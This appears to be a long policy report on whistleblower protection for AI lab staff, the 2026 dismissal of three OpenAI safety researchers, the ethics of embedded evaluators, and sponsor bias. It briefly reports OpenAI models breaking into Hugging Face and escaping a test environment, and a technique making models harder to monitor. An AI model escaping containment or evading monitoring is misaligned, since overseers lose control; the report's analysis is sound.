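Labs can accept the first principle with little risk to their legitimate secrets, because employees can criticize a lab without revealing any. The fourth is much riskier, because an employee who is sincerely mistaken might publish details of a security weakness or a dangerous technique, and nobody could withdraw them afterwards. The signatories tried to limit this danger by making public disclosure a last resort, but they didn't say who decides whether the other processes have failed. A credible independent body, as described in the second principle, would make the fourth less necessary.

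### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws can override a contract, but only for certain people who make certain disclosures to certain recipients. The table compares the main AI-specific law in the United States, the leading federal bill, and the European Union's rules.

| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US federal bill) | EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act |
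|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees of frontier developers whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and independent contractors | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff |
| Which disclosures | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security | Breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats the purpose of its rules |
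| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with authority to investigate | Regulators, the Justice Department, Congress, supervisors or internal investigators | The employer or a public authority; the public in limited cases |
| Remedy | Court orders to stop retaliation, and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees | National remedies, which must include interim relief and full compensation |
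| Status | In force since January 2026 | In a Senate committee as of June 2026; also offered as an amendment to the defence bill | In force, with AI Act breaches covered from August 2026 |

SB 53 covers few people. An engineer who works on training speed and notices a dangerous flaw may fall outside it, since risk is not part of that engineer's job. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Employees who are covered get stronger protection. Once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company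 asked the state for a tougher law in August, after its models broke into Hugging Face.

Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by the Republican Chuck Grassley, introduced the federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The bill before the U.S. Congress would stop employers from dismissing, demoting, threatening, blacklisting or harassing a whistleblower. It also extends to conditions after employment ends, which would matter for former staff who still hold shares. A worker would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided the case within 180 days, the worker could take it to a federal jury, according to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes in *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* that NDAs and arbitration agreements would not block these claims. Arbitration moves disputes out of open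 court, where the public could learn about them.

*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, lists 22 groups that wrote to the committee in favour of the bill. But LegisLetter's *S. 1792* shows no action on it between its introduction in May 2025 and June 2026. Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons then offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes in some form. Democrats blocked the defence bill on 14 July for reasons unrelated to AI, as Zengerle (2026) reports in *US Senate Democrats block $1.15 trillion defense bill over Iran war objections*.

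The EU's directive covers the widest range of people and is the only one of the three to protect some disclosures to the public. People can go public if they have already reported a breach and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger. The directive also shields them from liability for breaking an NDA if they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary. But each member state has its own version of these rules, and most frontier labs are in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco who reports a breach of the AI Act to Brussels may find it hard to use a European remedy against an American employer.

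### Dangerous but legal

Many whistleblower laws protect people who report a violation of the law, but few laws deal specifically with AI. An employee may believe that a model could help someone build a weapon, or that the lab's monitoring would miss serious misbehaviour. If no rule requires the lab to test for that danger or fix its monitoring, the employee has no violation to report.

Legislators drew the line there because a court can compare a company's conduct with a statute's requirements, but judging whether something was too dangerous may require settling a technical dispute. Employers also fear that a broader rule would protect disclosures about every policy argument an employee loses.

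Sayidali and colleagues answer that US federal employees have had a broader rule for decades. The law protects them when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, and courts have not required an imminent catastrophe. Koch runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, so the article is advocacy, but its legal point is easy to check. New York already applies a similar standard to private employers. British law, which is relevant to Google DeepMind's London staff, also protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken a rule.

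Suppose an OpenAI employee had warned a government agency before the Hugging Face incident that the models might escape from their test environment. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether current law would have protected that person. The federal bill probably would have, if the danger was specific enough.

SB 53 uses similar words but adds a high threshold. The danger must arise from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee who expected an escaped model to cause $5 million of damage would not qualify on that ground, but might on another. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee who sees the company ignoring it can report a breach of the law, though this protection depends partly on what the company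 chose to promise in the framework.

The EU's AI Act achieves a similar result through a general duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A lab that neglects a serious danger may therefore be breaking the law. It is less clear how far this duty covers models that a lab uses only internally.

### Reporting inside the lab

Most people with a concern will tell a manager before they contact a regulator. SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to let covered employees report internally and anonymously, to send the employee monthly updates, and to inform directors every quarter. These duties help because a report that only one manager sees is easy to lose.

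Labs have been slow to publish their own reporting policies. OpenAI released its "Raising Concerns Policy" in 2024. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven AI companies to have published such a policy in full. In the October 2024 version of its main safety policy, Anthropic described an anonymous channel for reporting company violations of the policy. It also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed.

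A published policy lets staff and outsiders hold a company to its wording. To judge whether the reporting channel works, readers would also need to know how many people used it, what the company did about their reports, and what happened to their careers. A lab could publish the totals without identifying anyone.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and was for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing is weaker evidence of retaliation than it may seem, because safety staff object to things regularly, so almost any dismissal of one will come soon after an objection. Stronger evidence would be a change in how managers assessed the person's work after the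 objection, or lighter treatment of others accused of the same conduct.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The next day, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) relayed reports that some of the material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

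Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They say that they followed the company's working norms at the time, and they deny being the source of an article in The Information about a technique that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They argue that the leak damaged their own efforts to get several companies to limit such techniques.

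Their individual cases differ:

- Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to Forlini, he says that OpenAI told him, aloud and not in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Korbak and colleagues add that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while the work went on.
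- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow a model's reasoning. The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026) reports his account that OpenAI dismissed him for speaking too much to outside safety organisations. The letter describes him as checking with his managers, discussing the work with board members and executives, and removing sensitive details before sharing documents.
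- Wang says that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In the letter's account, the company had given her access for recruiting, she asked for its removal when she no longer needed it, and the IT department failed to act. The messages appeared in her own inbox, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She reported this to the executive within minutes.

OpenAI answered the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company also said the investigation had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns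 or speaking out". Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. That conflicts with what Korbak says he heard in the meeting. On 23 October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still reported both accounts.

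OpenAI has not publicly said which policies the three broke, what information they mishandled, who received it, or what the further breach of trust was. It may have good reasons, since details could expose the confidential material, invade the researchers' privacy or complicate a lawsuit. California employers can also generally dismiss people without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is legal. But a company with a weak case would also prefer to say little, so its silence is not evidence for either side. The researchers have given much more detail, though they chose what to include. They also mention a rumour that someone had shared a memo meant for the board, and say that OpenAI never raised it with them.

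Both accounts could be partly true. If the written rules were strict and everyday practice was looser, someone could have broken a rule while doing what colleagues and managers expected. There should be records of Wang's request to the IT department, Balesni's exchanges with his managers and Korbak's messages to METR. An outside investigator could settle much of the disagreement by comparing these records with the policies in force on the day.

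OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers over confidential information before. In 2024, The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* named them as Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov. In Aschenbrenner's version, described in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024), he wrote a memo criticising the company's security and shared it with the board after a serious incident. The main official reason for his dismissal was a different document, which he had sent to outside researchers for comments six months earlier. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him he was fired rather than warned because of the security memo. Mowshowitz stressed that this was only Aschenbrenner's side, though OpenAI had not denied it when he wrote.

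The resemblance between 2024 and 2026 has at least two explanations. OpenAI may use its information rules against awkward employees. Safety researchers also consult outsiders more than most staff do, so they would break such rules more often even if managers applied them fairly. Comparing how OpenAI treated similar breaches by people in other teams would help distinguish these explanations, but only OpenAI has that information.

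None of the laws in the table clearly protects an employee who shares confidential information with a private evaluator such as METR, which is not a regulator, a member of Congress or a manager. A covered employee in California who reported a catastrophic risk to the attorney general would be legally protected, but someone who told METR the same thing would have to rely on OpenAI's permission. The three say they had that permission, or reasonably thought they did, and do not present themselves as whistleblowers.

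Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors. The first fear did not come true, since OpenAI named METR one of its four embedded assessors in November. The second has more support, because the agreements fell far short of employee-level access. The researchers also asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. The interview rules in OpenAI's agreement with Apollo meet part of that request.

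## What does an embedded researcher owe the people being studied?

Contracts and whistleblower laws determine much of what a lab's employees can tell an outsider. An embedded researcher also has duties to those employees, which grow with the length of the visit. An employee who shares an office with a researcher for three months has much less control over what gets recorded than someone answering a survey, who knows when the questions start and stop and can skip one. A remark at the coffee machine may end up in the researcher's notebook.

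Participant observation works partly because people forget about the observer. Bruno Latour took notes openly at the Salk Institute for twenty-one months, and few people can stay on their guard that long. As they relax, they behave more naturally and the notes become more useful. But their original consent means less as time passes, so it may be weakest when the observer is learning the most.

Embedded researchers also come to seem like colleagues. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the evaluators company equipment and a workspace in its offices. After a few weeks of shared lunches, an engineer who complains about a manager may think she is talking to a friend, and the evaluator may not know whether to write it down. The confusion is worse when the researcher is an actual colleague. Crooked Timber's essay on Silicon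 Valley describes ethnographers who work for technology companies and treat their own workplace as a field site. Their co-workers' agreement to work with them doesn't count as consent to appear in their fieldnotes.

Anthropologists have detailed rules for this kind of research. The American Anthropological Association's *Code of Ethics* (2012) treats consent as a continuing conversation, the quality of which matters more than a signed form. Researchers must explain their aims, methods, funders and the likely effects of the work, and must ask for consent again if the research changes in a way that directly affects participants. For example, an evaluator who came to test a monitoring system might become interested in why managers ignored a warning about it. The engineers agreed only to explain the software, so the evaluator should ask whether they also consent to giving evidence about their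 managers.

Nobody will enforce the code at an AI lab, because the association does not rule on complaints of unethical behaviour and most embedded evaluators are not anthropologists. But the code is relevant to four problems that evaluators are likely to meet there.

### When managers consent for their staff

A lab's executives decide whether to admit a researcher, and the staff find out afterward. A junior engineer can in principle refuse when her manager asks her to spend an hour with an evaluator, but the manager will know she refused and may wonder what she is hiding. If her work visa depends on her job, she is even less free to refuse. Pre-approved interview lists, like the one in OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, add to the pressure because managers know whom they put forward.

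The American Anthropological Association tells researchers to avoid settings where consent may not be truly voluntary. Taken strictly, this would rule out most workplace research. It would also let the staff of a dangerous business block an inspection, and few people think a bank clerk should be able to withhold the accounts from an examiner.

A sensible approach is to treat consent to study the work separately from consent to study the people doing it. The company can agree to open its logs, models and procedures, and explaining them is part of an engineer's job. But only the engineer can agree to be quoted, or decide to discuss her fears, career plans or opinion of her boss. A researcher can protect that choice by approaching people directly, inviting more of them than the study needs, and never telling managers who declined.

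### When a team is too small for anonymity

Anthropic could go back to the five people who gave worrying answers in the 16-person survey that METR criticised, so it evidently knew who had given each answer, and none of the 16 could have given an unwelcome one anonymously.

Removing names helps little in a group of this size. If a report states that two of the three people on a safety team thought a test was inadequate, the third person knows what both colleagues said. A manager guessing at random has a one in three chance of naming both critics, and managers usually know enough about their team to do better.

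The anthropologists' code lets researchers use pseudonyms and blur details, but it also requires them to warn participants that confidentiality may fail despite their best efforts. Blurring makes it harder for readers to judge a source. They can give much more weight to an account of a failed test from "a researcher who ran the test" than from "a member of technical staff", but if only two people ran it, the more specific description could help a manager identify the source.

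One compromise is to publish the vague description and, with the speaker's permission, give the precise one to a second evaluator who can vouch for it. Researchers can also show people their quotations before publication, because staff know better than a visitor which phrases their colleagues would recognise.

### When researchers read internal messages

Several safety researchers criticised OpenAI for keeping evaluators out of its Slack, and they had good reasons to want the messages. But an engineer who messaged a teammate two years ago never agreed to take part in a study. The same channel may hold messages from contractors and people who have since left, and no researcher could get consent from all of them.

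The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to such material, including internal Slack channels, documents and code, so that the model could review a risk report. Employers can usually read their staff's work messages already, but a model can search years of conversation for everyone who ever expressed a doubt, which no manager has time to do.

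The code exempts "fully public spaces" from the need for prior consent. A channel with thousands of members is fairly close to a public space, unlike a private exchange between two engineers. An evaluator could reasonably read the large channels once the lab had told all its staff about it, leave private messages alone, and ask people before quoting them. The lab should also promise not to punish anyone for what the evaluator finds in old messages. Some people will move their awkward conversations elsewhere after the announcement, but they cannot easily move messages they have already sent, which may be the ones an investigator needs most.

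### Guilty knowledge

Social scientists use the term "guilty knowledge" for what a researcher learns in confidence about wrongdoing or danger. An ethnographer who has promised confidentiality to a lab's testing team might hear that someone deleted bad results just before a model's release. Staying silent could leave the public in danger, but reporting the deletion could expose the person who talked, who may have been the only one to object, and would lead everyone else at the lab to avoid researchers.

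Under the American Anthropological Association's code, obligations to participants usually come first, and the duty to do no harm can outweigh the search for knowledge. That does not decide this case, since either choice may harm someone. The code leaves the decision to the individual researcher.

Researchers can make the decision easier by telling staff at the start what they will not keep secret, such as a serious danger to people outside the lab, and whom they would tell first. Some staff will then say less, but they will know what they are risking.

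Researchers also cannot promise more secrecy than the law allows. Mario Brajuha, a doctoral student, was working as a waiter to study restaurants when his workplace burned down in suspicious circumstances. A grand jury demanded his fieldnotes, and in 1984 a US appeals court overturned a ruling that had protected them. Notes that name people can put them at risk, so researchers should leave out names they do not need.

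Embedded evaluators have a further problem because they owe confidentiality to the lab as well as to its staff. Despite Anthropic's redactions, METR could still publish its broadest conclusions about risk, so if it had thought the danger was high, it could presumably have told the public without giving all its reasons. An ethnographer under an ordinary NDA might be unable to do even that, except where whistleblower law allows it.

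Some anthropologists have wanted to prevent this conflict by refusing secret work altogether. Inside Higher Ed reported that members of the American Anthropological Association voted in 2007 to restore wording from their 1971 code, which barred them from giving sponsors any report the public could not also read. The vote was advisory. The confidential reports METR wrote for four companies in early 2026 would have broken such a rule, but a company needs private reports to fix security flaws before attackers learn of them. The association's 2012 code accepts some limits on publication where participants have freely agreed to them or need protection.

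### The Human Terrain System

That vote came during a dispute about anthropologists working for the US Army. *The Human Terrain System* (Sims, 2015) describes a programme that placed civilian social scientists with combat brigades in Iraq and Afghanistan between 2007 and 2014 to help commanders understand the local population.

The executive board of the American Anthropological Association (2007) quickly objected. It pointed out that the researchers could not always distinguish themselves from soldiers, and that people in a war zone could not freely refuse to talk to them. The researchers' duties to their units might also conflict with their duties to the people they studied, especially if commanders used the information to choose targets. The board thought the programme could endanger other anthropologists too, because people abroad might take them for agents of the military.

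The association did not oppose all military work. In *AAA Commission on the Engagement of Anthropology*, Goodman, Price and colleagues (2007) saw opportunities as well as risks in such work and did not recommend that anthropologists avoid it.

In December 2009 the same commission published a finding on the programme itself. In its central sentence, which the blog Circling the Lion's Den (2009) reproduces, the commission objected that the military mission determined what the researchers studied and that no outside body reviewed their work. It also objected that they worked in a war, as part of a counterinsurgency campaign, among people who might feel coerced. It concluded, as quoted in Time, that such work "can no longer be considered a legitimate professional exercise of anthropology". According to ASIS's *Anthropology and the Army* (2010), the commission also found the programme's goals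 irreconcilable, because it was supposed to gather research data and intelligence while helping to defeat an insurgency.

Steve Fondacaro, who managed the programme, answered that it followed the Defense Department's rules on research with human subjects and did not help to select targets. In Iraq, he said, one team learned that Sunnis in the north felt shut out of a provincial election because most polling stations were in the south. The team suggested free buses, the provincial government provided them, and the election passed without violence. However, Time also reported that one of the programme's anthropologists was not worried if troops used her information to kill or capture an insurgent. The programme may well have prevented some violence, but its researchers could not honestly tell people that it was safe to talk to them.

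Some of these concerns also apply when a lab hires someone to study its staff. The lab chooses the questions, the staff may feel unable to refuse, and managers may use the answers against the people who gave them. An evaluator with a company laptop can be hard to tell from an employee, just as an anthropologist in fatigues was hard to tell from a soldier. The commission's concern about outside review also applies directly.

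The comparison with the Human Terrain teams fails on the stakes, because an engineer who says the wrong thing may be fired but not killed. Frontier lab engineers are also well paid and can hire lawyers. More importantly, the Human Terrain teams helped a powerful army understand people with much less power, whereas embedded evaluators examine a powerful company partly on the public's behalf. The comparison is closer when a company studies its own workforce, and closer still when it studies contract workers who rate its models' answers and have little job security.

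### Two companies that studied their own staff

A small AI startup and Microsoft both published studies of their own workers in 2026. The lead researcher on the startup's study was also its AI governance officer, responsible for making the company follow the rules. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) describes a 90-minute workshop in November 2025 at which eight colleagues discussed how to meet 14 requirements of the EU's AI Act.

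The participants got an information sheet three days before the workshop. The workshop was part of their paid work, but they could choose whether to let the researchers use their data, and Jarvers told them that refusing would not affect their jobs. The researchers acknowledged that the group was too small to make the survey answers anonymous, so they promised to keep the answers confidential and not to show individual ones to the employer. An outside researcher helped run the workshop and took separate notes. Papakyriakopoulos, who had no tie to the company, met Jarvers every week to question the insider's assumptions. The company could check the paper for trade secrets but could not change or block its findings.

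Some of those findings were mildly awkward for a governance officer. Seven of the eight participants agreed that governance competes with product improvements for time and money, and developers said technical documentation had "negligible" benefits beyond compliance.

Microsoft's study was far larger. For *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 employees about what makes a good human colleague and a good AI tool. They then invited 20,000 staff to take a survey and received 1,534 valid responses. Microsoft's own institutional review board, a committee that checks whether research treats its participants properly, approved the study. Taking part was voluntary, and the researchers told interviewees that they could skip questions or withdraw. They removed identifying details from the data, used anonymous survey links and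 sent no reminders.

| Safeguard | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Separate consent for research data (startup) | Staff could attend the workshop without giving the researchers their data | The governance officer would know who had refused |
| Outside co-facilitator and co-author (startup) | People with no job at the company could challenge the insider's reading of events | They still depended on the insider to explain the company |
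| Company review for trade secrets only (startup) | Managers could not remove bad news | The lead researcher still worked for them |
| Large survey with anonymous links (Microsoft) | Most people could answer without anyone knowing | An unusual job history or a detailed comment could identify someone |
| De-identified interviews (Microsoft) | Readers could not see names | Colleagues might recognise a story |
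| In-house review board (Microsoft) | Someone other than the researchers considered the risks first | The board belonged to the employer |

The startup's promise to keep individual answers from the employer was weak because Jarvers, one of the people holding the answers, was an employee and had to keep the roles of researcher and employee separate. The outside co-author could have collected the answers and passed on only a summary, which would have protected the participants better with almost no drawback. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos acknowledge the wider problem, warning that people may respond differently to a colleague and that Jarvers had a professional stake in governance work succeeding.

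Microsoft's respondents were better protected because there were more of them, but the protection wasn't complete. The survey asked about discipline, years in the industry, age range and gender, and respondents came from 23 disciplines. With five bands each for age and experience, and counting only two genders, there would be 23 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 1,150 possible combinations. An average combination would include about 17 of the 20,000 people invited, which is reasonably safe, but a rare one might include only one person. The researchers also had AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google check how they had categorised the interview transcripts, which an interviewee might reasonably want to know before agreeing to talk.

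Microsoft's board is in-house, which is not unusual, since universities also review their own staff's research. But a university seldom employs the participants as well. Microsoft's arrangement seems adequate for a study of what makes a good colleague. For a study of whether managers punish people who report safety problems, staff would have good reason to want a board that their employer did not run.

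### Research without permission

These studies all needed a company's permission, and companies often refuse. In the early 1980s, 36 companies turned down the sociologist Robert Jackall, who wanted to study the ethics of American managers, before some let him in. If researchers can study only organisations that agree, those with the most to hide can decline. Some sociologists therefore defend covert research, which is done without the knowledge of the people being studied.

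Defenders of covert research can point out that consent rules began as protection for people with very little power. David Price, an anthropologist on the Human Terrain commission, told the journalist Josh Keller that the first codes for research on humans came out of the Nuremberg trials. Prisoners needed that protection much more than a corporation with a legal department does. The British Sociological Association accepts that covert methods may sometimes be justified, and mentions cases where powerful or secretive interests restrict access.

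The American Anthropological Association makes no such exception. Researchers do not meet the ethical requirements of its code if they mislead participants about the purpose or sponsor of a study, or leave out facts that might affect a decision to take part. The footnote to this rule cites an article by David Calvey, a sociologist who worked undercover as a nightclub bouncer in Manchester, but the article defends covert research as a legitimate tradition.

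A strong reason to reject deception is that the people deceived are rarely powerful. A sociologist who took an engineering job at a lab to study it would lie to recruiters and teammates every day, and might never meet the chief executive. Kai Erikson argued in 1967 that sociologists should not misrepresent themselves to enter private settings, partly because they cannot foresee the harm they may do to people who had no chance to protect themselves. Deception would also hurt other researchers, because labs already worry about spies and would probably make it harder for any outsider to get in if they discovered that an employee was secretly studying them.

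Covert research also carries legal risks. In the 1990s, ABC reporters used false job histories to get work at the supermarket chain Food Lion and secretly filmed how staff handled food. In 1999, an appeals court cut the company's damages to two dollars but held that the reporters had trespassed and breached their duty of loyalty. A covert researcher at an AI lab would also have signed an NDA, and the lab might be able to claim much larger losses.

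Defenders of covert research are right that companies can veto open research, but researchers have other ways around the veto. They can interview staff outside the building, as Hugh Gusterson did with nuclear weapons scientists, and publish the names of labs that refuse them. Legislators can give inspectors a right to enter, which removes the veto without deceiving anyone. Covert research would be easier to justify if all of these had failed and the suspected harm was serious.

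An employee who took a job honestly and began keeping a diary after something alarming happened did not lie to get in, but her colleagues still do not know that she is writing about them. The code sometimes allows researchers to get consent afterwards, so before publishing she could ask her teammates whether she may use what they told her. Her managers would probably refuse, but she could still reasonably describe their official decisions, because those are the company's conduct rather than part of their private lives.

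## Does working close to a lab bias the researcher?

An evaluator who has spent three months winning engineers' trust may find it hard to write that their work is poor. The evaluator may also hope for another invitation, or a job. These are different possible causes of bias, although people tend to call them all capture. A rule that deals with one may do nothing about another.

### From self-interest to shared beliefs

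The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of capture in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He argued that industries usually seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, whereas many people had assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. A rule that keeps out competitors might be worth millions to each of a few firms and cost each customer a few cents, so the firms lobby hard while most customers never hear of the rule. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be higher in states where farmers owned many trucks and lower in states where railways relied on short hauls, which trucks could most easily take over.

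This theory fits embedded evaluators only loosely, because they can't ban a lab's competitors or fix its prices. But a favourable report may reassure customers and legislators, and the lab can offer access in return.

In a 2014 essay on the financial crisis, the law professor James Kwak doubted that self-interest alone explained why American regulators had been so lenient with banks before 2008, since many regulators sincerely believed that financial innovation was good for the public. He suggested that regulators also adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people whose status they admire, and people they know socially. He called this "cultural capture." He thought these influences mattered most when a question was too complex for the evidence to settle, which describes many questions about AI risk.

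### Five routes to a biased finding

Money is the easiest influence to spot. An evaluator who depends on a lab's fees loses income if the lab hires someone else, even if no single payment depends on a result. In October 2026, Anthropic listed METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture among its evaluators, and said that evaluators should not depend on Anthropic financially or operationally. Accenture had formed a multi-year partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to corporate clients. Accenture could survive losing that business, but it would probably be disqualified under the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, which says evaluators should do no other significant business with a lab.

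Career prospects can influence people whom no lab has ever paid. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them and to other likely employers. These patents drew fewer citations, a sign of lower quality. A researcher who evaluates AI models might likewise be lenient toward a future employer. But if labs prefer to hire whoever finds the most serious flaws, the same incentive could make evaluators stricter.

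The cooling-off periods in OpenAI's agreements may reduce the career incentive, but they don't address friendship or a shared outlook. Suppose an evaluator and a lab's researchers all believe that advanced AI is coming soon and that careful companies should be among those building it. They might argue about whether a monitoring system works and never ask whether the lab should be training the model. A shared outlook does not always favour the lab, since people who all entered the field because they feared a catastrophe could overestimate the danger together.

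Evaluators can also make mistakes because they depend on the lab for information. In September 2026, METR published a preliminary assessment of how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research (METR, 2026). It relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own, with ten business days of access to the model. If some of Anthropic's scores had been wrong, METR could have repeated the error even if it had no wish to please the company.

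Spot checks would help with this. If 20 of the 212 scores were badly wrong, a random sample of 30 to re-run would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of the wrong scores. METR would have to choose the 30 itself and be able to reproduce the tests.

A lab's choice of evaluators can bias the results even if the lab influences none of them. Imagine ten qualified evaluators who disagree about how likely it is that a lab's safeguards have a serious flaw. Their estimates run from 5% to 50% in steps of five and average 27.5%. If the lab gives access only to the three least worried, the public will hear an average estimate of 10%. Rules about payments or future jobs would not change this, because all three gave their honest estimates. The remedy is for someone other than the lab to choose the evaluators.

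### Telling capture from honest agreement

An evaluator who agrees with a lab may simply have seen good evidence. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited the book containing Kwak's essay, complained that scholars diagnose capture too readily. They wanted accusers to say what the public interest required, then show that policy had moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry had tried to cause this shift. In AI evaluation, it is hard to say what the public interest requires because nobody knows the true level of risk. Intent is also hard to show when capture is cultural, since friends can influence each other without trying.

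A lab could check for this bias by giving the same unredacted evidence to a second team with no ties to the lab. If both teams reached similar conclusions, friendships with lab staff would be less likely to explain the first team's view. Evaluators could also write down their estimates before they enter the lab, then record which evidence changed their minds. A large shift towards the lab's view with little new evidence would suggest bias.

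Another sign of bias is uneven scrutiny. Anthropic, for example, followed up only the worrying answers in its staff survey, and an evaluator might similarly re-run only the tests with alarming results. Readers could also check whether an evaluator is gentler with the lab where it has the most friends, though labs differ in so many ways that they would need many assessments to tell.

None of these comparisons alone would show whether working close to a lab biases the researcher. A second team might disagree with the first because it understands the models less well, and two teams might agree because they share a blind spot.

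### What happened in drug research

Medicine has much better data on how sponsors affect findings, because thousands of trials have tested similar products with different funders. Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, published the main review on the subject in 2017. Andreas Lundh, Lisa Bero and colleagues looked for papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funders. They found 75, which according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* compared more than 8,000 trials. They pooled the results where they could.

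| How often studies had this feature | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product worked | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions that agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Low risk of bias from poor blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

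A risk ratio of 1.27 means sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked. If 60 of every 100 independent studies had found this, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would have. The result for harms is too uncertain to draw much from. An earlier version of the review covered 48 papers and, according to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, found sponsored studies less likely to detect harm.

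Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks for bias could not account for the difference. Sponsored studies were about as good as the others at assigning patients to treatments at random and keeping track of them. They were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who got which treatment.

The likely reason is that those checks cover how researchers carried out a study, while a sponsor can influence which study they carry out and what happens to it afterwards. A company can test its drug against a weak competitor, or against a good one at too low a dose. It can measure many outcomes and emphasise the best, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. *Negative pressure wound therapy*, a study of missing trial data on a wound treatment, lists several of these practices among those other researchers have linked to industry sponsorship. The conclusion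 can also be more favourable than the data justify, as the fourth row of the table suggests.

Part of the gap probably exists because companies pay for trials of products that are more likely to work. But that cannot explain the results of trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed these trials in 2006 and found that the overall result favoured the sponsor's drug in 90% of the company-sponsored ones. Olanzapine and risperidone each beat the other in trials paid for by their own makers.

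More recent evidence supports this. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with at least some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Publishing the full protocol made no obvious difference. Results favoured the sponsor in 90% of trials that did so and 84% of those that didn't, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

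*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a review of 67 trials of additives in infant formula, found positive results in 32 of 40 industry-funded trials (80%) and 7 of 11 trials with other declared funding (64%). The ratio, about 1.26, is almost the same as Cochrane's. The review reports no significant link between funding and the trials' conclusions, but with only 11 trials in the comparison group, it could not have reliably detected a difference of that size.

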